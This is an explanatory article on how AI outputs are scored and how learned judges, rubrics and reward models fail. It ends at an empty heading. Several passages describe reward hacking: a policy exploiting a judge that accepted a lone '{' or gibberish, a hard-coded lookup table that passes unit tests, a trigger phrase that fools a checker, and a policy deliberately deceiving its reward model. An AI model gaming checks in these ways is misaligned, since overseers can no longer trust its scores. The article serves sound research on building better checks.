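# Checking AI outputs on verifiable, semi-verifiable and open-ended tasks, and the risks of learned judges

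## What makes a task checkable

A large language model is a program that produces text in answer to a request, called a prompt. Developers need to score these answers to measure how good a finished model is and to train the next one, commonly by rewarding good answers so that the model gives them more often. Both uses require a check, which here means any procedure that turns an answer into a score, whether it is carried out by a program, a person or another model. The true objective is what the people who set the task want from an answer. The score is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that objective, as an exam mark is for a pupil's understanding.

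How good a stand-in anyone can build depends first of all on the task.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Some tasks are easier to check than to solve because the solver has to search through many possibilities and the checker looks at only one. Solving a sudoku means trying many digits and abandoning most of them, while checking a completed grid only requires reading each row, column and box once. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example, the product of two 1000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but anyone who is given them can confirm the answer in a split second.

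Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when producing it requires no search. In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which a checker can hardly confirm without adding them again. Much the same is true of factual questions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 language models solve problems from nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and judge proposed solutions. Judging helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles. It helped less with factual and specialist knowledge, because marking such an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. For example, a model that misremembers the date of a treaty will accept the wrong date.

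Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei observes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but establishing its benefits would take years. Medical advice is also hard to check, because the doctor learns the outcome months later, if at all, and nobody sees what would have happened under different advice. Even code, the usual example of checkable output, can be hard to check for security, because tests try only some of the inputs an attacker could choose. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that writing a program may be straightforward, while showing that it has no security holes can take a full audit.

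### From verifiable to open-ended

A task is verifiable if a fixed program can decide whether an answer is correct, as with adding up a restaurant bill or solving a sudoku. A task is semi-verifiable if a check can reliably settle only some of what matters. The check usually compares the answer with a reference answer prepared beforehand, or applies a rubric, which is a list of explicit and usually weighted criteria. For example, the minutes of a meeting must include every decision, but they can do so and still be unclear. A translated recipe must keep the original quantities, though its wording may vary. A task is open-ended if it has many good answers and no agreed test of correctness, such as writing a wedding speech or advising someone on whether to take a job in another city.

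*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a similar three-way division from information theory. It defines a task's reliability ceiling as R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the wanted output Y and I(X;Y) is the amount of that uncertainty the prompt X removes. Any shortfall from 1 is divided into a resolvable gap, which more information would close, and a subjective gap, which nothing would close. Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither gap. Medical diagnosis and factual questions have only a resolvable gap, since more tests or a reference book would help. Creative writing and open-ended advice have a subjective gap.

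Majumdar also compared benchmarks on which the leading models' scores had bunched together. The best mathematics scores were nearly perfect, while most of the best writing scores were well below the maximum. He takes this as a sign of the subjective gap, though inconsistent grading would probably produce a similar pattern. His division also concerns how far the right answer is settled, which is different from whether anyone has a way to check it. For example, the facts may fully determine a diagnosis that no affordable test can confirm.

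Whether a task is verifiable therefore depends on both the task and the checks available. A competition mathematics problem is tedious to mark by reading the argument but trivial to mark with an answer key. A test suite, which is a set of inputs with their expected outputs, makes a coding exercise similarly easy to mark. Wei uses the term front-loading for doing the hard work once so that every later answer is easy to check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation (2025)* recasts even open-ended tasks as multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. The drawback is that choosing the best of several speeches is a different skill from writing one.

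A single request can combine verifiable, semi-verifiable and open-ended parts. Suppose someone asks for a plan for a four-day trip to Rome for under €600, with opening hours and a description that will make two reluctant teenagers want to come. A program can add up the costs. A reference list can confirm most of the opening hours, as far as the list is complete and up to date. Whether the description will persuade the teenagers is a matter of judgement. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) breaks such prompts into a checklist and has a language model mark each item. Averaging over many items evens out some of the marker's mistakes, but it also gives partial credit to an answer that leaves out something essential.

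Many partial checks can show that an answer is bad but not that it is good. For example, a holiday plan that exceeds the budget has failed, but staying within budget doesn't rule out a terrible holiday. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) places public unit tests and format rules in this class because they test necessary conditions, so they rule out bad answers much more dependably than they certify good ones.

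### Conditions for a good training check

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the score can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a shorter list, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It adds that the task must be resettable, so that the model can start a fresh attempt.

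Making a check repeatable takes some engineering when a model acts on a computer instead of just writing text. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a system that operates software through its screen, fixes a starting state for every task and requires the check to return 0 there and 1 at a reference finished state. It then stress-tests the check separately, because a check can accept the reference state and still not match the instruction. Speed matters too, because hardware can sit idle while a check runs. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the accelerator produced each proof step in milliseconds and then waited seconds for the proof checker.

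Noise comes in two forms. A false negative is a right answer that the check rejects. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions an answer of "180 minutes" that was marked wrong because the key had "3 hours". A false positive is a wrong answer that the check accepts, such as a sorting program that passes every test but crashes on an empty list. Misspecification is a mismatch between what the check rewards and the true objective, and it can occur even when the check applies its rule correctly. For instance, a word limit meant to encourage concise answers gives full marks to a short answer that misses the point.

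When every attempt at a task fails, a pass-or-fail score gives no guidance, but a graded score might, because it can still rank the answers. Yet *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many training systems deliberately reduce the score to pass or fail, because a coarse score leaves the model less room to exploit the check.

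Wei derives what he calls "verifier's law" from his five properties. It holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. This is a conjecture. Verifiability has no unit of measurement, so "proportional" is used loosely. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and models have solved most of them so far. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so this evidence comes largely from tasks that were chosen because they were checkable.

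Tasks called "hard to check" also differ from one another. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the easy/hard split to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, and a reader's comment on it singles out tasks that are merely expensive to check, a problem that money may solve. Models can still be trained on tasks whose answers no program can verify. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes training runs that used the same recipe but different prompts and rewards. Open-ended conversation improved only when the reward came from a reward model, a model trained on human or AI judgements to give an answer a numerical score. This score is a learned proxy, and so is the verdict of an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade answers or choose between them.

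### The training loop, and selection without training

Researchers call the model in training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt. One widely used form of the loop, Group Relative Policy Optimization, starts by sampling several answers to the same prompt, say eight. The check scores all eight. The training program then compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the policy, so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Then it moves on to the next prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the comparison as

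A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where r_i is the score of answer i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight answers pass with a score of 1 and six fail with 0, the mean is 0.25. Each passing answer gets about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every A_i is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The true objective appears nowhere in the formula. As Gupta and Joshi note, the method amplifies whatever the check accepts, false positives included.

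Trainers often penalize a model for moving away from its original policy, using KL divergence to measure how far it has moved. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the original model answered a yes-or-no question "yes" half the time and the trained one does so 90% of the time, it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, write the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times this divergence. The best policy under that objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows as exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. With a pass/fail score and β = 1, the probability of passing answers relative to failing ones rises by a factor of about 2.7; with β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The penalty is common where the reward is a matter of taste and open to exploitation.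 Mittal and colleagues report that for verifiable tasks, many trainers now remove it by setting β to zero.

The same pressure can act without any training. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers, the check scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. With a pass/fail check, the equivalent is to keep sampling until an answer passes. Lu and colleagues work out that, with unlimited attempts, the share of delivered answers that are correct equals the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a model is right 60% of the time and the check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the check accepts 54 right and 8 wrong. Users therefore get a correct answer 87% of the time, a gain of 27 points, but every wrong answer they still receive has passed the check.

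### Grading a model and training one

A check used to grade a finished model only has to be right about the answers that model gives. In training, the model's answers change in response to the check, so a small error in the check can grow.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts. The check accepts every correct solution, but it also accepts any answer that ends with the words "as required", which the model writes in 1% of its wrong attempts. An auditor who reviews the check's verdicts on 1,000 ordinary answers will find about ten errors and report an accuracy of 99%. But the check accepted only about 30 of those answers, so if it is used as the reward in training, a third of the rewarded answers are wrong. Writing "as required" is also much easier than solving the problem, and if the model learns to do it every time, the check will be wrong about nearly every answer.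 If the ten errors had been random, the model would have had no pattern to exploit. Gupta and Joshi likewise find that random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may stall or wreck it.

Huang and colleagues saw this happen in mathematics. They tuned a small language model to judge whether an answer matched the key, and tested it on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. The tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. They then trained a policy using the rule-based checker, with the tuned judge assessing the answers that the checker did not accept. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply. The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o, score samples of the answers as a gold standard, which is a judge withheld from training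 that stands in for the true objective. Its scores diverged from the training reward and later fell steeply, because the policy had learned to exploit the tuned judge, which often accepted a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish.

This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task well. Overoptimisation is the broader term for optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving or gets worse (economists call the general tendency Goodhart's law). It can happen without an exploit as crude as a bracket. For example, a model rewarded for short summaries first cuts padding, but with further optimisation it starts to cut facts.

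*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that a reward model, which is a learned check, is trained on a finite set of answers. As the policy changes, its answers resemble that set less and less, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Checking can get harder even when nothing selects for answers that fool the check. In the experiments of *Variation in Verification* (2025), language models acting as checkers were less able to spot the mistakes of stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without a reference answer, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. They infer that an audit on a fixed set of answers may understate how often a policy in training will produce errors it can exploit, but add that no study has yet measured this directly during training.

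## How each kind of check turns an answer into a score

The errors that a policy can exploit depend on how the check arrives at its score. Some checks are fixed programs with no learned judgement in them, and others are models trained on nothing but people's preferences. The same small question can show how each of them works: how much of a medicine should a child weighing 18 kg receive, at 15 mg per kg of body weight? The answer is 15 × 18 = 270 mg. (The medicine is fictional, and none of this is medical advice.)

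### Answer matching

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from the model's response, normalises it (puts it into a standard form), and compares it with a key, here "270 mg". Suppose the model writes, "The child weighs 18 kg, so the dose is 15 × 18 = 270 mg." The matcher has to pick out the last of four numbers. Normalisation might remove the space and the unit, and the comparison then finds that 270 equals 270.

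A right answer can fail at any of these steps. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures in the old checker for a public ranking of language models. The checker required every solution to end with a set sentence, so it extracted nothing when a model put the answer in a box instead, as DeepSeek's models usually did. When it did find an answer, it sometimes misread it, for example by reducing the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0 or failing to interpret "100%". At the comparison step, it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. *TinyV* (2025) lists right answers that failed because of a space between "2" and "x" or a missing plus sign before an infinity symbol. Cai and colleagues describe an exact matcher that rejected 0.028672 because the answer key had the equal fraction 448/15625.

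Units cause similar trouble. If the reference answer is "270 mg" and the model answers "0.27 g", the dose is correct. But a matcher that compares text rejects it because the strings differ, and one that drops the units rejects it because 0.27 is not 270. Dropping the units also lets through "270 g", which is a thousand times too much. Converting every mass to milligrams before comparing fixes this, but someone has to write that rule, along with others for hours and minutes and for angles, where Huang and colleagues point out that 0.5π and 90° can be the same answer.

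Developers also have to decide which comparison to try first. The checker in *Omni-R1* (2026) starts with the most reliable one, comparing the answers as numbers if it can, then as mathematical expressions, and only then as text. It also has a few special rules for cases such as multiple-choice letters.

Numerical comparison usually allows some tolerance. With a reference answer of 270 mg, a 1% tolerance would accept 267.3 to 272.7 mg. Whether that is reasonable depends on the question, not just the answer key. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, note that 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π are different answers in an exact computation but may both be acceptable in an applied problem. Similarly, rounding 273 mg to 270 mg might be sensible for a parent measuring a dose with a syringe but wrong in an arithmetic test.

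In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao and colleagues try to learn such conventions from a checker's mistakes. Their system runs the checker on 5,000 labelled examples, groups the recurring errors, and drafts a rule for each group. A rule becomes code only if rerunning the examples shows that it introduces no new errors. Each piece of code returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and a language model decides the cases on which all the code abstains. This cut calls to the language model by 32%. In the hybrid checker of Huang and colleagues, the learned judge rechecks every answer that the rules mark wrong, whereas the code in *AutoVerifier* can reject some answers without a further check.

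Even good matching checks only the final answer. A model that guesses 270 mg, or makes two mistakes that cancel out, gets full marks. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call this spurious reasoning in their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Catching it requires checking the intermediate steps as well.

### Unit tests

Now suppose the request is for a function, a short piece of code that takes a child's weight and returns the dose, with a limit of 500 mg per dose. A correct function returns the smaller of 15 × weight and 500. A unit test runs the function on one input and compares the output with the expected value. The checker usually runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage.

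Suppose the test suite uses weights of 10, 18 and 20 kg and expects 150, 270 and 300 mg. A function that ignores the maximum dose passes all three tests, because the maximum only matters above 33.3 kg. A fourth test at 40 kg exposes the mistake, since the function returns 600 mg instead of 500 mg.

A lookup table can also pass, by returning 150 for 10 kg, 270 for 18 kg and 300 for 20 kg without calculating anything. Adding the test at 40 kg doesn't help if the model knows about it, because the table can include that value too. The usual defence is to keep some tests hidden or to draw new weights at random after the model has submitted its code. To check the outputs for random weights, someone has to supply either a trusted version of the function or general properties to test for. Two such properties are that the dose never exceeds 500 mg and that a heavier child never gets a smaller dose,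 but a function that gives every child 1 mg satisfies both.

Tests can also be too strict. If a test requires an answer of 277.5 mg for a weight of 18.5 kg, a function that rounds to 278 mg will fail, even if the request didn't mention rounding.

The score can be either all or nothing or the share of tests passed. With the four tests above, the function that ignores the maximum gets 0 if the score is all or nothing and 0.75 if it is the share passed. It gets 0.75 despite overdosing every child over 33.3 kg because all four tests count equally, even though one matters more.

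### Proof checkers

Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover every input. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a claim in a formal language, the model writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Lean lets users leave gaps in a proof and add their own assumptions, so a training check must reject proofs that contain either. An accepted proof then establishes the claim as written, unless the kernel has a bug.

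The remaining risk is that the claim as written differs from the one people had in mind. Suppose the aim is to prove that the dosing function is safe, and someone formalises this as

for every weight w, dose(w) ≤ 500.

A function that always returns 0 satisfies this, so the model can prove it safe in a line or two. The claim also has to include the conditions that dose(w) = 15w whenever 15w is at most 500, and dose(w) = 500 otherwise.

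A mistake in the conditions is harder to notice. If someone types the wrong sign or leaves out a zero, the claim might apply only to children who weigh more than 40 kg and less than 4 kg. No such children exist, so any statement about them counts as true in logic. Number types can also cause errors. Lean rounds down when it divides one whole number by another, so 7/2 equals 3, and a formula that looks right on paper can have a different meaning in Lean.

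The kernel checks the proof without any learned judgement. Translating the informal problem into a formal claim takes people a lot of time, so it is tempting to use a language model, which brings learned judgement into that earlier step. The kernel still guarantees the proof of the formal claim, but it doesn't check whether the claim faithfully translates the problem.

### Scoring against a reference answer

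Parents usually ask for advice in words instead of a number or a program. If the reference answer is "Give the child 270 mg," a matcher would reject nearly all of the many other good ways of saying this.

Early automatic scores counted the words an output shared with a human-written version. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human one. It penalizes translations that are too short, since a system could otherwise score well by writing only the few words most likely to match. *ROUGE* (2004) similarly counts overlapping words, sequences and word pairs in summaries, but gives more weight to how much of the human summary the machine's version covers.

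Word overlap is a misleading measure when a single word matters more than the others. "Give the child 720 mg" shares four of its five words with the reference, while "The right dose is 0.27 g" shares only "the", so the dangerous answer scores much higher than the correct one. Such scores are a poor reward for individual answers, but they were still useful for comparing translation systems, because over a large collection of text better translations tend to share more wording with human ones.

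An LLM judge can compare meanings instead. It reads the question, the reference and the model's answer, and judges whether the answer agrees with the reference. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) writes this as a reward r(x, a, y), where x is the question, a is the reference, written by an expert, and y is the model's answer. The result can be a yes or no, or a grade. In one method tested in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 against the reference, and the training program rescaled the rating to lie between 0 and 1.

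Giving the judge a reference makes its job much easier. It can accept "0.27 g" just by converting grams to milligrams, without any knowledge of the medicine. But every verdict is now a prediction by a trained model, which can be wrong. In one case from Cai and colleagues, the task was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100, which equals −50. The model copied the sum incorrectly and ended with a row of empty answer boxes, and the judge accepted the response despite having the key. Huang and colleagues found that judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict are much easier to fool with meaningless text than judges that give the verdict straight away. If the reference is wrong, a judge will also score answers against it, just as a matcher would.

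### The probability of the reference

It is also possible to use a reference without any separate judge. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. It therefore also gives a probability to any answer someone else has written. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, turn this into a reward. The policy writes its reasoning, the training program puts the reference where the policy's own answer would go, and the reward is

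R = π(y* | x, z),

which is the probability that the policy π gives to the reference y* after the question x and its own reasoning z.

Suppose the policy has written "15 × 18 = 270" and now gives the correct answer, "270 mg", a probability of 0.9. The reward for that reasoning is then 0.9. If the policy had written "15 + 18 = 33" instead, the probability of "270 mg", and therefore the reward, might be 0.01. An exact matcher would give the same rewards on average, because after the correct calculation the policy would write "270 mg" nine times out of ten. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective if only one string counts as correct. They also show that using the probability is less noisy, since the reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy writes.

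The equivalence no longer holds when the right answer can be written in several ways. If the reference is "270 mg" and the policy would write that half the time and "0.27 g" another 40% of the time, its reward is 0.5 although it is right 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that a single reference was still enough to train on in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) instead lets the policy write its own answer and then measures how likely the policy is to produce the reference after that answer. A policy that treats "0.27 g" and "270 mg" as interchangeable should give the reference a high probability after either.

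Training of this kind also makes the policy more likely to write the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues weight this effect by the reward, so training hardly raises the probability of "270 mg" after "15 + 18 = 33". Two earlier methods they discuss apply the full effect whatever the reasoning was. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches a model to give the expected answer even if its own reasoning leads to a different one.

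Longer references need another adjustment. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unlikely token can make it very low. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare a reference whose three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one where they are 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times the first, although the only difference may be that the policy was more likely to use a synonym. Yu and colleagues therefore average the token probabilities, which gives 0.54 and 0.55.

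Averaging has its own drawback, because the score can stay high when the word that matters most is unlikely. If each of the five words in "Give the child 270 mg" is one token, and the policy assigns 0.95 to each of the four ordinary words and 0.01 to "270", the average is 0.76. Yu and colleagues partly correct for this by subtracting the score that the reference gets when the policy does no reasoning, and setting negative results to zero. If that baseline is also 0.76, reasoning that leaves the probability of "270" at 0.01 scores zero, while reasoning that raises it to 0.95 scores 0.19.

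In all these versions the policy is in effect its own judge, so training the policy also changes the judge. The reward may rise because the reasoning has improved, or because the policy now assigns a higher probability to "270 mg" regardless of what came before.

### Rubrics

A good reply to a parent contains more than the dose. A rubric spells out what else it should contain and what it should avoid. Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric asks for a single overall judgement, an analytic one scores several aspects such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic one reduces each criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the answer. An atomic rubric for the medicine question might have these four criteria:

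- +5 if the answer gives the dose as 270 mg or an equivalent amount
- +3 if it states both the minimum time between doses and the maximum number of doses a day
- +2 if it shows the calculation
- −4 if it suggests measuring the medicine with a kitchen spoon

An LLM judge decides for each criterion k whether it holds (g_k = 1) or not (g_k = 0). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as

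R = [sum of w_k g_k over positive weights + sum of |w_k|(1 − g_k) over negative weights] / sum of all |w_k|.

An answer's score is the sum of the absolute weights of the positive criteria it meets and the negative criteria it avoids, divided by the sum of the absolute weights of all the criteria. Suppose the model replies, "15 × 18 = 270 mg, and wait at least six hours before the next dose." It gives the dose, shows the calculation and doesn't mention a spoon, but it leaves out the maximum number of doses. It should earn (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or about 0.79. If the judge wrongly credits the +3 criterion for the maximum number of doses, this incomplete answer gets a perfect score of 14/14.

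Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges make this kind of mistake in a few recurring ways. A judge may accept an answer that meets only half of a two-part criterion, as here with the time between doses. It may credit something the answer only implies, for instance by inferring a limit of four doses a day from six hours between doses. Or it may accept a general remark on the right topic, such as "be careful with repeated doses", in place of the specific information. Dash and colleagues ask their judge about each item several times and calculate the share of yes verdicts. This helps when the judge's verdicts vary, but not when it misreads the criterion the same way every time.

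Under this formula, an empty answer scores 4/14, or 0.29, because it doesn't recommend a kitchen spoon. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead subtracts points for each negative criterion that holds and divides the total by the positive weights alone. The empty answer then gets 0 and the reply above gets 7/10. For any one prompt, the two conventions' scores differ only by a constant shift and a scaling factor. Group Relative Policy Optimization normalizes scores within each group, so it produces practically the same update from either. The choice matters if the trainer adds the rubric score to another reward or leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

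Weights also determine how much a serious error lowers the score. A reply that gives the right dose, shows the calculation and recommends a kitchen spoon scores 7/14 under the first formula. That may be too high for a reply that could lead to an overdose. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed serious error cancels the credit for the positive criteria and for the final answer, so this reply would get nothing for either. But this veto also makes a single mistake by the judge much more damaging. If the judge misreads "do not use a kitchen spoon" as a recommendation, a careful answer loses all of that credit.

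Rubrics take time to write, and language models now write many of them. Gunjal and colleagues had a model use a reference answer to write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They tried two ways of scoring answers. In the explicit version, a judge marked each criterion separately and a formula added up the results with fixed weights, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. People don't have to choose numerical weights for the implicit version, but they can't tell how much each criterion counted.

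A program can mark some criteria and a judge the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can verify from "fuzzy" ones, for which an LLM judge compares the answer with a reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. In the medicine rubric, an answer matcher could check the dose, and the judge could mark the advice about timing. If a program gives partial credit based on how many characters would have to change to turn the answer into the reference, a text with one mistake and a text with ten can both score above 0.9, and the difference then has little effect on the ranking.

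Gunjal and colleagues point out that answer matching is a special case of a rubric, one with a single criterion. If that criterion is "the final answer matches the key", with a weight of 1, the formula gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A test suite scored by the share of tests passed is also a rubric, with equal weights and a program as the grader. Any learned judgement therefore comes from whoever writes the criteria or from the grader, not from the formula.

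### Preferences

For some qualities of the reply, such as whether it reassures a worried parent, nobody may be able to write satisfactory criteria. People can still say which of two replies they prefer. The most common way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

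P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one people prefer. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance.

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. To train it, developers collect many pairs of answers to the same prompts and record which one people chose. The training program then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

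loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If the model scores it 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. Suppose 100 parents compare "270 mg." with a reply that gives the same dose and explains how to measure it, and 73 prefer the longer reply. The loss is lowest when the longer reply scores about 1 point more. After training, the reward model can score a new answer without comparing it to a second one.

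Only the differences between scores have meaning. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged, so no particular score means "correct". If both replies in a pair give the wrong dose, people will still prefer one of them, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. People who don't do the multiplication may also prefer a warm, detailed reply that gives 720 mg to a curt one that gives 270 mg. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to pick up on such superficial features, including length and formatting.

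The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one scale fits everyone. If half the parents strongly prefer short replies and the other half strongly prefer long ones, the best-fitting difference between the scores of short and long replies is 0, as if nobody cared about length. And if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model has to predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if the real figure is different.

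An LLM judge can replace the reward model, the human raters, or both. It can rate a single answer, for example from 1 to 10, as in another of the methods that Gunjal and colleagues tested. Direct ratings take little compute but are often coarse, since several answers may all get an 8. The judge can instead compare two answers and choose the better one. The order of the answers can influence the choice, so a careful setup runs each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. Comparing every pair among the eight answers in a training group takes 28 comparisons, or 56 with both orders, and the share of comparisons that an answer wins can serve as its score. Comparing each answer with one fixed alternative takes only eight comparisons, or 16 with both orders.

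Developers can change an LLM judge's criteria by rewriting its prompt, whereas changing a reward model's standard generally requires collecting new comparisons and retraining the model. But without a reference or a rubric, the LLM judge has to calculate the dose itself and may get it wrong too.

All these checks depend on something that people supply, even where a program does the marking:

| Check | What people must supply | Where learned judgement enters | Error to expect |
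|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A key, and rules for formats, units and rounding | Nowhere, unless a model handles the leftover cases | Rejects "0.27 g"; accepts a lucky guess |
| Unit tests | Inputs with expected outputs, or properties to test | Nowhere, unless a model writes the tests | Accepts a function that fails on an untested weight |
| Proof checker | A formal claim | Only in translating the claim, if a model does it | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong claim |
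| Word overlap | One or more reference texts | Nowhere | Prefers "Give the child 720 mg" to a correct paraphrase |
| LLM judge with a reference | A reference answer and a grading prompt | In deciding whether the two agree | Accepts a wrong or empty answer |
| Probability of the reference | A reference answer | In the policy's own probabilities | Undervalues right answers in other words |
| Rubric with an LLM judge | Criteria and weights | In marking each criterion, and often in writing it | Credits a criterion that the answer only partly meets; misses what the rubric leaves out |
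| Reward model | Many comparisons between answers | In the whole score | Favours length, tone or confidence over accuracy |
| LLM judge without a reference | A grading prompt | In the whole verdict | Repeats the policy's mistakes; favours one position in a pair |

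## What theory predicts when a model is trained on an imperfect check

Every kind of check makes mistakes. When a model trains against a check, some mistakes only slow learning, while others make the model worse the longer it trains. Several mathematical results help to tell these cases apart, each under assumptions that a real check may not meet.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such breakdowns into four kinds. Suppose a reward model scores answers to gardening questions, and the longer answers in its training data were usually better.

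In the regressional kind, the score is partly luck, so the highest-scoring answer is probably both good and lucky. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes answers outside the range in which the pattern held. If the training answers were at most 400 words long, the reward model may still add points for length at 3,000 words, even though readers stop reading well before then.

In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't bring about the goal. The longer answers may have been better because expert gardeners had more to say, in which case padding an answer adds length without adding expertise. In the adversarial kind, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A policy that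 learned how the reward model scores answers and deliberately deceived it would be another example.

### Noise that only wastes effort

The regressional kind has a simple model. Let V be the true value of an answer and E the check's error, so that the score is U = V + E. Assume that V and E both follow normal distributions (bell curves) and that E is independent of V, so good and bad answers are equally likely to get lucky. The best estimate of V for a given score u then lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Since E is independent of V, that covariance is just Var(V), and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(E). If the errors average zero, this gives

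expected V = mean of V + (u − mean of V) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

Suppose true quality averages 50 points, and both quality and error have a standard deviation of 10. The fraction is then 1/2. An answer that scores 70 has an expected quality of 60, and one that scores 90 has an expected quality of 70, so expected quality rises by half as much as the score. If the error has a standard deviation of 20 instead, the fraction is 100/500, or 1/5, and the expected quality of an answer that scores 90 is only 58.

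If a check's errors are independent normal noise, a higher score means higher expected quality, however large the noise. Optimising harder wastes effort on luck but never lowers expected quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which applies this formula to reward models, also reports experiments in which true quality fell while the proxy score kept rising. Independent normal noise can't cause that fall, which the paper attributes mainly to extremal Goodhart.

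*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. It suggests that this kind is the easiest to beat, because you can use probability theory to calculate how far to discount a high score. But discounting every score by the same fraction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same answer still ranks first. The ranking changes only if the check is noisier for some answers than for others. In the example above, an answer that scores 70 on the more accurate check has a higher expected quality (60) than one that scores 90 on the noisier check (58).

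### Rare but enormous errors

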